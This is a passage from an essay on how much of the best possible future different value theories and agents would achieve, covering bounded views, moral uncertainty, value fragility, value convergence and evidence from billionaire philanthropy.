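These are serious objections, but they don't all count against easygoing views in particular. Separate aggregation with a ceiling on humanity's contribution violates stochastic dominance too. If it has no lower limit, it is even more likely to favour extinction, because the good elsewhere can't offset even a few bad star systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse still say that separate views without a meaningful lower limit are perhaps the least implausible bounded views. Of these objections, only scale-tipping is a reason to prefer separate aggregation to joint aggregation,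 but separate aggregation strangely implies that spreading near-perfect utopias can ruin the future.

### Why someone might still be easygoing

Linear views have their own extreme implications, of a kind philosophers call fanatical. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. On a linear view, the gamble is worth at least 0.000009. Common-sense utopia occupies one of 10^22 star systems, so it is worth at most about 10^-22, even if it makes perfect use of that system. The gamble is therefore almost a hundred million billion times better.

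Bounded views avoid fanaticism, but they imply that we should reject some trades that look good. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, and then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting any extra life.

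Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive, all of which are unattractive. On a reckless theory, it is better to give up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something sufficiently better. On a timid theory, in some cases no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny fall in the chance of winning it. On a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. A theory that ranks prospects by their expected value is reckless exactly when value has no upper limit, and timid exactly when it has one.

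Timid theories can make the best choice depend on events in remote regions that nobody can influence, and they often require extreme caution about risk. Reckless theories conflict with plausible dominance principles, and they rank even a tiny chance of an infinite payoff above any guaranteed finite one. Defenders of a ceiling on value are therefore in no worse a position than defenders of a linear view.

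But a ceiling doesn't have to be low to prevent fanaticism. To rank common-sense utopia above the 0.001% gamble, we only have to value it at more than 0.00001. Someone who valued it at 0.001 would turn down the gamble and still think it lost 99.9% of the possible value. To count common-sense utopia as mostly great, we have to prefer it to a 50/50 gamble between a best feasible future and extinction.

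Many people probably would think that. Forethought's essay acknowledges this intuition but gives two reasons to distrust it. People are often insensitive to scale, for instance when they say how much they would pay to help different numbers of people. We also tend to imagine that some particular thing would make us almost perfectly content, then find once we have it that there is a lot more to want. We may make the same mistake when we imagine utopia. Some people may also reject the gamble only because it would be wrong to impose it on others, not because they think the best feasible future is less than twice as good as utopia.

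Another defence of easygoingness is to reject the scale, which assumes that any two prospects are comparable and that the comparisons obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Someone might think that neither common-sense utopia nor a universe of bliss is better than the other, and that they aren't equally good either. There might then be no probability of bliss that is exactly as good as utopia, and no fact about whether utopia achieves 1% or 90% of the possible value. Others deny that outcomes can be good or bad impartially, as opposed to good or bad for someone. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that such views may be reasonable, and call the assumption that all prospects are comparable very substantive. These views aren't easygoing by the official test, which needs numbers, but people who hold them can deny that a free and happy society has lost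 nearly everything just because it stayed small.

### A ceiling that rewards variety

The most developed recent defence of bounded value is the Saturation View, which MacAskill worked out with Christian Tarsney and set out in a 2026 Forethought draft, *The Saturation View*. The view represents all possible types of experience as points on an unlit colour wheel. Each good experience lights its own point and a small area around it. The more light an area already has, the less another experience adds, and no area can exceed a maximum brightness. The value of a world is the total brightness from good experiences minus the corresponding total for bad ones.

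In a toy version, the wheel has nine cells, and light of intensity x produces a brightness of x/(x + 1) in each. Endless copies of one excellent life can light up at most six cells, so their total value stays below 6, while a variety of excellent lives can approach 9. The view isn't fanatical because value has an upper limit, and MacAskill argues that this limit is independently justified because there are only so many kinds of good experience to create.

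Beckstead (2013) argued that views on which new lives add less value when many lives already exist run into extreme difficulties. A common complaint is that these views make the welfare of the ancient Egyptians relevant to whether we should create more people now. On the Saturation View, their welfare is relevant only if their experiences were very similar to those of the new people and such experiences were already extremely numerous. For small or varied populations, the view gives nearly the same results as adding up welfare.

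The Saturation View is fussy despite its ceiling. MacAskill told readers of the Forethought draft that the view makes a near-best future a very narrow target. A universe full of joyful, highly diverse lives might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all those lives were broadly human, with no alien or artificial forms of life. The toy version doesn't show this, because six of its nine cells already make up two-thirds of the maximum. In the full version, each type of life covers only a tiny part of the wheel. The galaxies of self-sims would do badly on this view. A few copies of each owner would be worth nearly as much as on the total view, but the later trillions would add very little.

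The view also shares some problems with other bounded views. A reader pointed out that if the universe is infinite and varied enough, the value of every kind of good experience may already have reached its ceiling, so that nothing we do can add value. The draft accepts this for the simplest version of the theory, but suggests using numbers that allow for infinitely small differences, so that one more good life still counts as an improvement. Applying the same ceiling to bad experiences leads to what MacAskill calls the "cheap suffering" problem. Once a world contains enough suffering of some kind, creating one life barely worth living could justify adding a vast amount more of that suffering.

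Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* rejects the whole approach. It argues that value comes from people working out in their own lives what is worth caring about, and that no one can write that knowledge down and compute it. This is a reason to doubt that anyone can measure how far a society falls short of the best, but it does not show that a free society would come close.

### Uncertainty between moral views

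Most of us aren't certain which of these views is right. As an illustration, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider someone who gives equal credence to three of them: an unbounded linear view, a view with limits on both goodness and badness, and a view with a limit on goodness only.

| Future | Unbounded | Limits above and below | Limit above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
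| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | -1 | -1 | -10,000 |

The average value of common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533, so it barely qualifies as mostly great. Someone with these credences would seem to be easygoing about it.

But we get that average only if we treat the gap in value between extinction and the best feasible future as equally large on all three views, and nothing in the views themselves supports doing so. Each view specifies only how its own differences in value compare with one another, so multiplying all of its numbers by ten wouldn't change what it implies. To average across views, we have to choose a common unit, which philosophers call normalising. If the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is just over 1.2 times as large on the unbounded view as on the other two, utopia's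 score falls below 0.5.

We could instead assume that all three views agree on the size of a different gap. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a pairwise method. The unbounded view and the view with only an upper limit both count bads in proportion to their amount, so we can naturally suppose they agree on how bad the worst future is. The two bounded views agree about futures better than extinction, so we can match them there. These methods give very different scores for common-sense utopia when applied to the figures above.

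| What the views are assumed to agree on | Utopia's value as a share of the best feasible future |
|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 |
| The gap between the worst and the best future | 0.40 |
| The gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.40 |
| Pairwise: the badness of bads, then the goodness of goods | 0.0003 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the first three methods because they depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using the first method would then have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight in ordinary decisions. It would be very odd for an unbounded view to become irrelevant because there turned out to be more to gain.

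They find two other methods more plausible: the pairwise method, and one that gives each view the same variance across a fixed range of possible outcomes, so that no view has higher stakes than another overall. With either method, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones, so this fussy view has the most influence when we compare futures that are better than extinction.

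The choice of method can also reverse practical recommendations. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a cautious option, with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction, to a risky option, with a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If the views agree on the gap between extinction and the best future, the cautious option is much better and the risky one is far worse than extinction. If we equalise variance, the cautious option is only slightly better. With the pairwise method, the risky option scores about ten times as high as the cautious one, based on the figures in the first table and counting the near-best future as 1 and dystopia as the worst feasible future.

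They draw no firm conclusion from this, but note one way to resist the influence of the unbounded view. Before knowing what the world was like, a supporter of that view would have wanted it to count most in worlds where we could create far more value than in ours, perhaps infinitely more. If each view has a limited amount of influence to spread across possible worlds, the unbounded view should have very little influence in ours.

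Without some such limit, fanaticism returns. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if we handle moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility, anyone with any credence in a reckless theory must be reckless themselves. A person who adopted a low ceiling to avoid betting everything on a 0.001% chance would still have to take such bets if they thought the linear view might be right and the prize was large enough.

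## How much is lost when an agent's values are slightly wrong?

Even if very good futures are rare, a civilisation could reach one by deliberately aiming for it. But many of the agents who aim carefully will have values that differ a little from the correct ones. Value fragility is the claim that a future intensely optimised for one set of values is worth little by the standard of slightly different values. If that is true, the average value-efficiency of other owners' uses of their galaxies could be close to zero, even when the owners are thoughtful and well-meaning.

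### Three missing values

The idea comes from *Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It describes minds that share all but one element of human values.

- A mind without boredom might find its favourite experience and replay it until the end of time, in every region it can reach.
- A mind that doesn't care whether its feelings are about anything real might feel that it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without having done any of these things.
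- A mind that places no value on subjective experience might make real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy.

Yudkowsky thinks each of these omissions would remove nearly all of the future's value: "A single blow and all value shatters." Some other omissions would do less damage.

Yudkowsky answers the objection that this is parochial by saying that a galaxy of strange beings with incomprehensible pleasures would be a good outcome. But wanting such a galaxy is itself a human value, and the galaxy won't come about unless someone who wants it has the power to create it. Greater intelligence wouldn't supply the missing values either. An efficient agent explores only while exploring helps it achieve its goals, then repeats the best option it has found. Humans want novelty for its own sake because of how we happened to evolve.

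However, these futures wouldn't seem empty to supporters of the total view, who don't mind repetition, or to hedonists, who don't mind illusion. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith points out that a decent number of people hold views like these. An omission destroys all value only if nothing else has value without the missing element, which is most plausible when that element is consciousness.

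### Pushing a measure to its maximum

Carlsmith says the closest thing he has found to a formal argument for value fragility is extremal Goodhart, named after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once people start to target it. Suppose one scale ranks outcomes by their true value and another is slightly wrong. The two agree closely about the outcomes people can bring about today. But a very powerful agent searches a much larger space of outcomes, and in most of that space the two scales no longer agree. The highest possible score on the wrong scale is then no evidence of an outcome's true value, so we should expect that outcome to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is almost worthless.

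The argument depends on agreement breaking down completely, but ordinary statistics gives a much milder result. In *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) begins with the fact that the person with the strongest grip usually doesn't have the strongest arms, although grip strength and arm strength are closely related. If both follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, the loss is modest, because the person with the strongest grip in a large group will, on average, be about 90% as far above the mean in arm strength as the person with the strongest arms.

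Alexander thinks that moral systems that agree about ordinary cases disagree dramatically about extreme ones. We learn words like "happy" and "good" from familiar examples, and several different rules can fit the same examples. Scandinavians give their lives the highest ratings, while Latin Americans report the most positive emotion, so people who agree about nearly every ordinary case could still disagree about which region is happier. Likewise, utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules agree we should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor. But at the extreme, Alexander suggests, the utilitarian fills the universe with rats on heroin, the believer has us sing praises forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and the rule-follower makes everyone a libertarian.

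Alexander compares this to the San Francisco Bay Area's trains. It doesn't matter which line you take from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but beyond that point one line ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. The believer considers a universe of euphoric nerve tissue an abomination, whereas someone looking for strong arms would consider a strong grip second best.

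These examples are caricatures involving moral systems that disagree about fundamentals. They show that views can agree on every familiar case and still have completely different ideals, but not that this is typical of views that differ only slightly. Carlsmith says the extremal Goodhart argument isn't airtight, and that its defenders need to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down.

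### What fragility requires

In later work, Carlsmith separated several claims that people tend to confuse. Value fragility is the claim that if two agents' values differ slightly even after reflection, a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values will, by default, be quite low in value for the other. But it doesn't imply that people's values will still differ after reflection.

That is a separate claim, which Carlsmith calls extremely non-convergent reflection: agents with slightly different desires and convictions will end up with at least somewhat different values. Either claim could be true without the other, since a wide range of people might arrive at exactly the same values, or might arrive at different values and still think highly of one another's ideal futures. If both are true, you would probably be disappointed by the ideal future of a friend who disagrees with you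 about a few things.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives reasons to expect people's moral views to diverge as they reflect. If two people start at the same spot and each walk ten metres in any direction, they will still be close together, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction will have put them far apart. Most people have done very little moral reflection, so their present agreement may be poor evidence that they would still agree after much more. Some of that agreement also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, after years of pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. However, the walking analogy assumes that reflection is at least partly random. If good arguments pull people towards the same conclusions, more reflection will bring their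 views closer together.

Fragility also matters in practice only if real agents optimise intensely enough. The standard illustration is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Carlsmith notes that this example assumes the agent cares only about outcomes, has values that are linear in resources, cares equally about all future times, and wants endless copies of a single thing. Real agents might have none of these traits. The paperclip maximiser's values are also nothing like ours, so even weak optimisation for paperclips would produce little that we care about. When two sets of values are similar, as with hedonism and preference theories of wellbeing, optimisation for one has to be much more extreme before the result is poor by the standards of the other.

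Carlsmith's last version is that a future shaped by many agents, none of whom has exactly your values, will also be worth very little to you. One argument for this is that sophisticated agents will strike bargains until they act like a single agent with blended values. Another is that they will divide up the universe and each optimise their own part, so that we get a universe of paperclips, staples and thumbtacks instead of one of only paperclips. Carlsmith hasn't found a convincing explanation of how a balance of power would help, though many people feel that it would, perhaps because rivals would stop one another from going to extremes. An owner with undisputed control of a galaxy can optimise it as intensely as a dictator could optimise the universe.

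### Paperclippers to each other

People have mostly used the fragility argument to argue that an AI with slightly wrong values would create a worthless future. Carlsmith observes that it also applies to humans, since their values differ too and the argument sets no minimum size for the difference. For example, classical and negative utilitarians have similar brains and styles of thought, and often read the same blogs, but the classical utilitarian's ideal is a universe of bliss, while the negative utilitarian's is nothingness.

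Even classical utilitarians might disagree after long reflection, with some concluding that the best possible pleasure is one kind of experience, "hedonium-1", and others settling on a slightly different kind, "hedonium-2". If only one exact kind counts, each group would find the other's galaxies as worthless as galaxies of paperclips. Yudkowsky has suggested that if we began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of the result would fall rapidly. Selfishness makes the problem worse, because selfish people each want good things for themselves.

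One possible reply, that humans would converge if they reflected for long enough, is what Carlsmith calls a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. The hypothesis is especially awkward for those who, like Yudkowsky, think nothing outside a mind corrects its goals. On this view, failed predictions can expose someone's false beliefs, but a person can pursue unusual goals consistently forever. If this lack of outside correction lets an AI's values drift in any direction as it reflects, it should let human values do the same.

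This reasoning implies that you should trust nobody but yourself, and not even yourself if a book or indigestion has slightly changed your values. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith describes it as a momentum towards deeming more and more agents misaligned, but he doesn't accept the conclusion. Avoiding it requires giving up or qualifying one of the premises, or showing that human values converge.

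### How slight is slight?

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples aren't small changes, because they set a whole component of human values to zero. She compares this to calling human faces fragile because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose. Software that has learned from many photographs almost never does, though Grace did once see it produce a face of neon green goo. Similarly, someone who writes down human values from memory might forget boredom, while a system that learns them from examples would probably get everything slightly wrong instead.

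In a simple model, a galaxy's value depends on pleasure and contact with reality, and both are essential. The galaxy's owner divides 100 units of resources between them, spending p units on pleasure and r on contact with reality, and the correct value of the result is √(p × r). An owner who gives pleasure a weight of w maximises p^w × r^(1-w) instead, by spending 100w units on pleasure. Every owner in the table optimises perfectly for their own values.

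| Weight the owner gives to pleasure | Units for pleasure and for contact with reality | Value, as a share of the best use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 50 and 50 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 60 and 40 | 98% |
| 0.9 | 90 and 10 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 99 and 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 100 and 0 | 0% |

In this model, moderate errors lose little value, however hard the owner optimises, and all the value is lost only if the owner drops a component completely. But the model fixes the list of goods in advance, so owners can disagree only about how to weigh them. In the hedonium case, they disagree about which of a vast number of possible experiences is good at all. If experiences slightly different from the best one have no value, even the smallest error loses everything. Whether value is fragile therefore depends on how steeply it falls as we move away from the best use. Nobody has measured this, and "slightly different"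 has no fixed meaning until we say how to measure the distance between two sets of values.

The comparison with faces also has a weakness, because Grace's examples are typical faces, while extremal Goodhart is about the highest-scoring outcome. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they tend to get patterned noise unless they add constraints to keep the image looking natural.

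Grace also argues that human values are a region, not a single point. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went. An AI whose values fell within the human region would be no worse, on average, than some other person in control. This is a good reply to anyone who fears an AI with slightly wrong values but wouldn't mind another person being in control. It doesn't show that the AI or the person would use resources well, and Grace accepts that the loss could still be huge if your ideal future is far better than other people's.

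### Satiable, kind or mild agents

Some values clearly aren't fragile in this way. An agent that wants at least one paperclip and has no insatiable preferences leaves almost everything for others, unlike one that wants as many paperclips as possible.

Carlsmith thinks that a little concern for other agents' values could easily make fragility false, especially if the agent's own values are comparatively satiable. Suppose an agent gives 99% of its moral weight to its own aims and 1% to yours. If it values both linearly, and a galaxy can serve either equally well, it will devote nothing to your aims, because by its weighting each galaxy does 99 times as much good when used for its own. If it instead values each set of aims by the logarithm of the resources they receive, it will give yours 1% of the resources. That might be nearly enough to satisfy your values if they have a low ceiling, but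 not if they are linear.

Agents might also optimise less hard. Some AI researchers have tried to design systems that pursue a goal only moderately or keep their side effects small, and a human civilisation could choose similar restraint. Carlsmith wonders whether that would be desirable, since a less optimised future sounds like a worse one. It would be worse if the agent had the correct values. For any other agent, restraint reduces the risk of ending up at the wrong extreme, but it also gives up any chance of reaching the right one by luck.

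Carlsmith's guess is fairly optimistic. He expects that slightly different versions of one person would often reach the same values, and he would not be surprised if the ideal futures of various other people were pretty great by his own standards. He admits that he can picture these futures only hazily, and the worry is that our intuitions come from familiar cases. Still, it would take a strong argument to show that the best future a kind and thoughtful person could design would be no better than paperclips, and the extremal Goodhart argument isn't strong enough.

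### Views that care mainly about suffering

Value fragility hardly applies to suffering-focused views, which give preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness or other goods. These views mostly require that certain things not exist, and most arrangements of matter contain neither bliss nor agony. A universe of paperclips, staples or rocks would be worthless to someone who wants bliss, but it would contain little suffering, so it would be close to the best possible outcome on a suffering-focused view.

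The same difference in values can therefore matter a lot to one agent and little to another. A negative utilitarian would find little wrong with a universe of pure bliss, but a classical utilitarian would see an empty universe as a total loss. This relies on Carlsmith's condition that most ways agents might steer the universe don't involve intense suffering. A paperclip maximiser that ran vast numbers of suffering minds to plan its factories would violate that condition.

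### Who would agree with whom?

If values are fragile, the worth of other people's galaxies depends on how many owners reach almost exactly the correct values and act on them. Forethought's essay describes three ways this could turn out under good conditions for reflection.

1. Almost no beings with different starting preferences converge. Nearly everyone else's share is then worth little to you.
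2. Humans generally converge with one another, but AIs and aliens don't converge with humans. What matters most is then whether humans stay in control.
3. A reasonably high fraction of humans, AIs and aliens all converge. It then matters much less who controls the resources.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a narrow target makes human-only convergence less plausible. This is the common view that humans would converge on the same values but AIs and aliens would not. Even two committed classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, out of a vast range mostly unlike anything humans have felt. Shared human preferences seem far too vague to settle these questions, so they would be very unlikely to produce agreement. People would also have to reflect in similar ways, for instance by agreeing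 on how much to favour simple theories over their initial intuitions. If humans did agree, the most likely explanation would be something outside human nature, such as decisive arguments or a goodness that anyone who has the best experiences can recognise, and that should persuade AIs and aliens too.

The argument is sound, but how much it shows depends on how similar humans are relative to how narrow the target is. Suppose agreement requires the same answers to 20 independent questions. If two humans agree on each question with a probability of 0.9, they agree on all 20 only 12% of the time. If the probability is 0.99, they agree on all 20 82% of the time. A human and an alien who agree on each question with a probability of 0.5 agree on all 20 about once in a million times. So humans could converge with each other but not with aliens even if the target is very narrow, as long as humans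 are similar enough. Two exact copies of one person who reflected in exactly the same way would hit the same target however small it was. Nobody knows how similar humans are in the relevant respects, but 99% agreement on questions that hardly anyone has considered seems optimistic.

The needle analogy also assumes that everyone will end up wanting one particular needle. A hedonist who found no reason to prefer hedonium-1 to hedonium-2 might be indifferent between them. Both kinds of galaxy would then be excellent, without anyone having to agree on a precise answer. "Mostly great" is also a demanding standard. Other humans' galaxies might be worth 10% of the best use, while an alien's might be worth a millionth. Then it would matter enormously whether humans stayed in control, even though nobody's values had converged.

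MacAskill and Moorhouse think broad convergence is more likely if there are objective moral truths, but such truths might seem bizarre to most people. People could also accept them without changing what they do, just as many people now believe they ought to give more to charity but don't. Or, if moral beliefs automatically motivate people to act, people might avoid learning anything that would make them give up what they want.

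MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless recommend acting mostly as if broad convergence is true, because they think we can achieve more if it is. Suppose that nobody converges, that you hold a billionth of all power, and that the future is on course for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you held all of it. Increasing your power a hundredfold over a lifetime might raise that share to a millionth. Now suppose that there is broad convergence and that a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of the possible value. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would also gain about a millionth of the possible value, and they think a dedicated person could do better than that. But the first gain is a share of what you would achieve with total power, while the second is a share of what everyone could achieve, as judged by the correct values. The two gains are equal only if those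 totals are worth the same, and someone who doubts that there are objective moral truths may see no reason to think they are.

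## Would people pursuing their own ends create much value?

Many owners of galaxies may never ask which use would be best overall. In *Why might the future be good?*, Paul Christiano (2013) contrasts two stories about how things could still go well. In the first, people who want the best for themselves bargain with each other and create a world that is good to live in. In the second, altruists use their influence to make the world good. If the first story is right, it hardly matters that most owners are selfish. Whether it is right depends on what people would want from their galaxies and what else they would produce while getting it.

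### What the very rich want more of

One hopeful argument is that greater wealth would lead people to act more altruistically. Most people want comfort for themselves and also care a little about others. Spending on their own comfort soon brings diminishing returns, but spending on others does so more slowly, because there is usually someone else to help. As people get richer, more of each extra dollar should therefore go to others. Someone millions of times richer than anyone today would give away nearly everything, even if they cared about others only weakly.

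Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* accepts that most resources will go to whichever preferences have the most slowly diminishing returns, but these preferences needn't be altruistic, as the owners who choose self-sims illustrate. Suppose an owner gets 1,000√x units of satisfaction from spending x dollars on comforts and y^0.9 from spending y dollars on monuments to themselves. The owner would spend about 17% of $5.9 million on monuments, about 98% of a billion dollars, and 99.99% of a trillion. These shares would be the same if the owner got y^0.9 units from helping strangers instead of from monuments.

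If an owner has two preferences that don't weaken as they are satisfied, the owner will devote all their resources to the stronger one. An owner with a weak preference for doing good will therefore put resources toward it only if all their other preferences do weaken as they are satisfied.

People might instead want to make copies of themselves, collect galaxies or gain status. Someone might want more galaxy-sized art installations than a neighbour has, but if both double their output, neither gets ahead. Religious believers might want as much worship of their god as possible.

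Unselfish owners could also be committed to a fixed cause. Philosophers distinguish wanting a particular thing that happens to be good (*de re*) from wanting whatever is best (*de dicto*). Someone who wants to help the poor only in the first sense wouldn't change course on learning that something else was better. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people today show little interest in discovering what is best and then doing it. Better advice might not change this, because people can choose advisers who already share their outlook, as politicians do.

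Altruists may still be overrepresented among people with insatiable preferences, because hardly anyone else today wants cosmic amounts of anything. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess a factor of ten, so if 1% of people were altruists, they would make up about 10% of those whose preferences are roughly linear in resources. But wealth and long reflection could give many other people linear preferences too.

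### What billionaires do with their money

Billionaires can already buy nearly any comfort that exists, so their giving is some evidence of what people do with wealth beyond that point. MacAskill and Moorhouse put total billionaire wealth at about $16 trillion and assume a 5% real return, or $800 billion a year. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of that income. That figure rests on the assumption that billionaires gave about a quarter of the estimated $190 billion donated in 2022 by people with more than $30 million, because they hold about a quarter of that group's wealth.

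The wealth figure is out of date. It came from Forbes, whose total rose from $16.1 trillion in 2025 to $20.1 trillion in 2026, according to City AM's *Forbes 40th Annual World’s Billionaires List*. UBS (2026) counts $19.7 trillion. *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide* (Gioino 2026) reports an estimate of $15.1 trillion from the research firm Altrata. Depending on which total we use, $50 billion is between 5% and 6.6% of a 5% return on this wealth.

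Giving has probably risen as well. The 50 biggest American donors gave or pledged $22.4 billion in 2025, 35% more than in 2024 after inflation, according to a tally discussed in *Bill Gates was a top 3 philanthropist last year* (Campbell, Schmitz and McDougle, 2026). The tally omits MacKenzie Scott, who says she gave $7.1 billion. If billionaires everywhere had increased their giving by 35%, they would now give $67.5 billion, or 6.7% of a 5% return on the new Forbes total. The share may be higher for the 400 richest Americans. A Forbes survey carried by Graphic Online found that their lifetime giving had risen by $32 billion in a year, which is nearly 10% of a 5% return on their $6.6 trillion of wealth. So 6% is still a reasonable estimate, though perhaps a little low. However, some of the biggest gifts go to foundations, which by law need to pay out only 5% of their money each year.

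It makes much more difference what we compare the giving with.

| Compared with | Amount | $50 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Billionaires' total wealth in 2026 (Forbes) | $20.1 trillion | 0.25% |
| The rise in that total since 2025 | $4 trillion | 1.25% |
| An assumed 5% return on it | $1 trillion | 5% |
| What billionaires spend or give away instead of reinvesting | $100–250 billion | 20–50% |

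The last share is a guess from a footnote by MacAskill and Moorhouse, and the dollar amount follows from it. That share weakens their case, because money that someone reinvests hasn't yet served any final purpose, and a large part of the money that has may have gone to charity, much as the hopeful argument predicts. But billionaires don't seem to be saving most of the rest for a good cause. Altrata expects them to leave $6.6 trillion to spouses and children over the next decade, about 13 times what they would give away at $50 billion a year.

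The richest may also give the smallest shares. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune* reports that 17 of the top 25 American donors have given away more than 10% of their wealth, but that only one of the 12 richest Americans, Warren Buffett, has done so. (This is partly arithmetic, since people who give away a lot of money are less likely to stay among the richest.)

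Some of this reluctance might not last. Elon Musk, whose fortune passed $1 trillion in 2026, complains that it is very difficult to give money away in a way that truly helps people (Fore 2026, *Even as Elon Musk calls philanthropy ‘very hard’*). Better knowledge could remove that difficulty. But donors now give mostly to things like universities and hospitals, which a very rich society might not need. On a linear view, a galaxy owner who wanted to do the most good would probably have to create vast numbers of new lives, and today's giving is poor evidence of whether people would want to do that. MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that the figures "weakly" suggest that greater wealth won't make people proportionally more generous.

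### Patience

Christiano expects altruists to gain influence for another reason. People who want to fill the universe with happy lives need resources as much as people who want to fill it with copies of themselves, so natural selection needn't favour selfish people, but it does favour patient ones. Suppose two equally rich families earn 5% a year on their wealth, and one spends 3% of its wealth annually while the other spends 1%. After 500 years, the thriftier family is about 16,000 times as rich.

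Christiano argues that this hasn't happened in the past because animals rarely plan far ahead and children don't reliably share their parents' values. If people could choose their successors' values directly, as they might with machine intelligences, patience would be a much greater advantage. Preferences about one's own near future would die out, and the remaining preferences would resemble people's stated moral views. He guessed that a world run on humanity's combined long-term preferences, with successful bargaining, would be perhaps 10 times worse by his standards than one run on his own values, but probably not 1,000 times worse. However, his impression of what people want in the long term came mostly from academics and intellectuals.

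Patient people aren't necessarily altruistic. Someone may care as much about their own copies in a million years as about themselves today, and an ideologue can be very patient. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people might permanently divide up the cosmos long before patient families had time to gain an advantage.

### Good things produced for other reasons

Selfish owners might do a lot of good without meaning to. Nearly three-quarters of the billionaires whom UBS surveyed plan to put more money into "moonshot" investments over the next 15 years, and others may benefit from those investments even if the investors want only profit or glory. The world is far richer than it was a few centuries ago because trade benefits both sides, even though very few people have ever tried to make the whole world rich. Perhaps people who seek good lives for themselves will similarly create a future full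 of good lives.

Forethought's essay describes two assumptions that would make this plausible. The first is that the value of a future is the total wellbeing in it. The second is that goodness is a property of experiences that we can perceive directly, so that having a good experience inclines us to believe it is good. People looking for the best life for themselves would then tend to discover the same kind of experience, so two hedonists would no longer end up with different kinds of hedonium. That kind of experience would also be the best by the correct values.

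Even then, an owner would have to want a galaxy's worth of bliss. Someone satisfied with a single blissful life would leave nearly all of their galaxy unused, so on these assumptions they would do far less good than a greedier egoist who filled theirs with blissful copies of themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in both assumptions but think nobody should be confident in either.

The owners of resources might also be unable to have the best experiences. A bat can't find out what it is like to be human and still be a bat, and the best possible experiences may be as foreign to us as ours are to bats. Owners could then create those experiences only for some other kind of being, and self-interest gives them no reason to do that. Owners also might not pursue what is best for themselves. Even if hedonism is true, for example, people might refuse to become machines for generating pleasure.

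Some things people need for almost any project may also be good in themselves. Candidates include knowledge, complex life, great feats of engineering and satisfied preferences. An owner who cares only about shrines still has to learn physics and build spacecraft. If knowledge is good in itself, that owner creates some value by learning physics.

But people who want something only as a means stop producing it once more of it no longer helps them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that someone who loves owning books will end up with many more than someone who just wants to be well read. How much good the shrine builder does depends on whether the useful part of the project grows with the whole. If every galaxy of shrines needs caretakers who use 5% of its resources, and they live as well as any beings could on those resources, the galaxy has a value-efficiency of 0.05. If the owner needs only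 a design, which takes the same work for one galaxy as for a thousand, the useful share shrinks towards zero as the owner's holdings grow. Knowledge is probably more like the design, since owners need almost no resources to copy a discovery. Satisfied preferences may not grow with the project either, because an owner who gets a billion shrines is still only one satisfied person.

### The lives nobody has a reason to create

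On the total view, the most valuable thing that owners would fail to create is probably more people. Owners who want good lives for themselves have no selfish reason to create good lives that don't benefit them. In a different context, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if the US fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, as it did in the late 19th century, the country would now have over a billion people. Americans have since become much richer and chosen smaller families, which suggests that people who can afford to support more lives often prefer to use their wealth in other ways.

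Christiano raises the same problem and adds that selfishness wouldn't ensure that the beings who do exist are happy. Nearly all resources might go to automation that experiences nothing, or to minds that crave survival but feel no joy. Such minds wouldn't redesign themselves to be happier, because happiness isn't what they want. The outcome would be better if productive minds were always happy, but he finds that implausible.

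For these reasons, Christiano thinks altruists would create most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of resources. This implies that if altruists' uses have a value-efficiency of 1, everyone else's must average below 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. This doesn't conflict with his more hopeful factor of 10, which concerned humanity's long-term preferences after selfish short-term ones had died out. He offered no measurement for either figure, and called his account of how much value selfish and altruistic resources create "mostly vague hand-waving".

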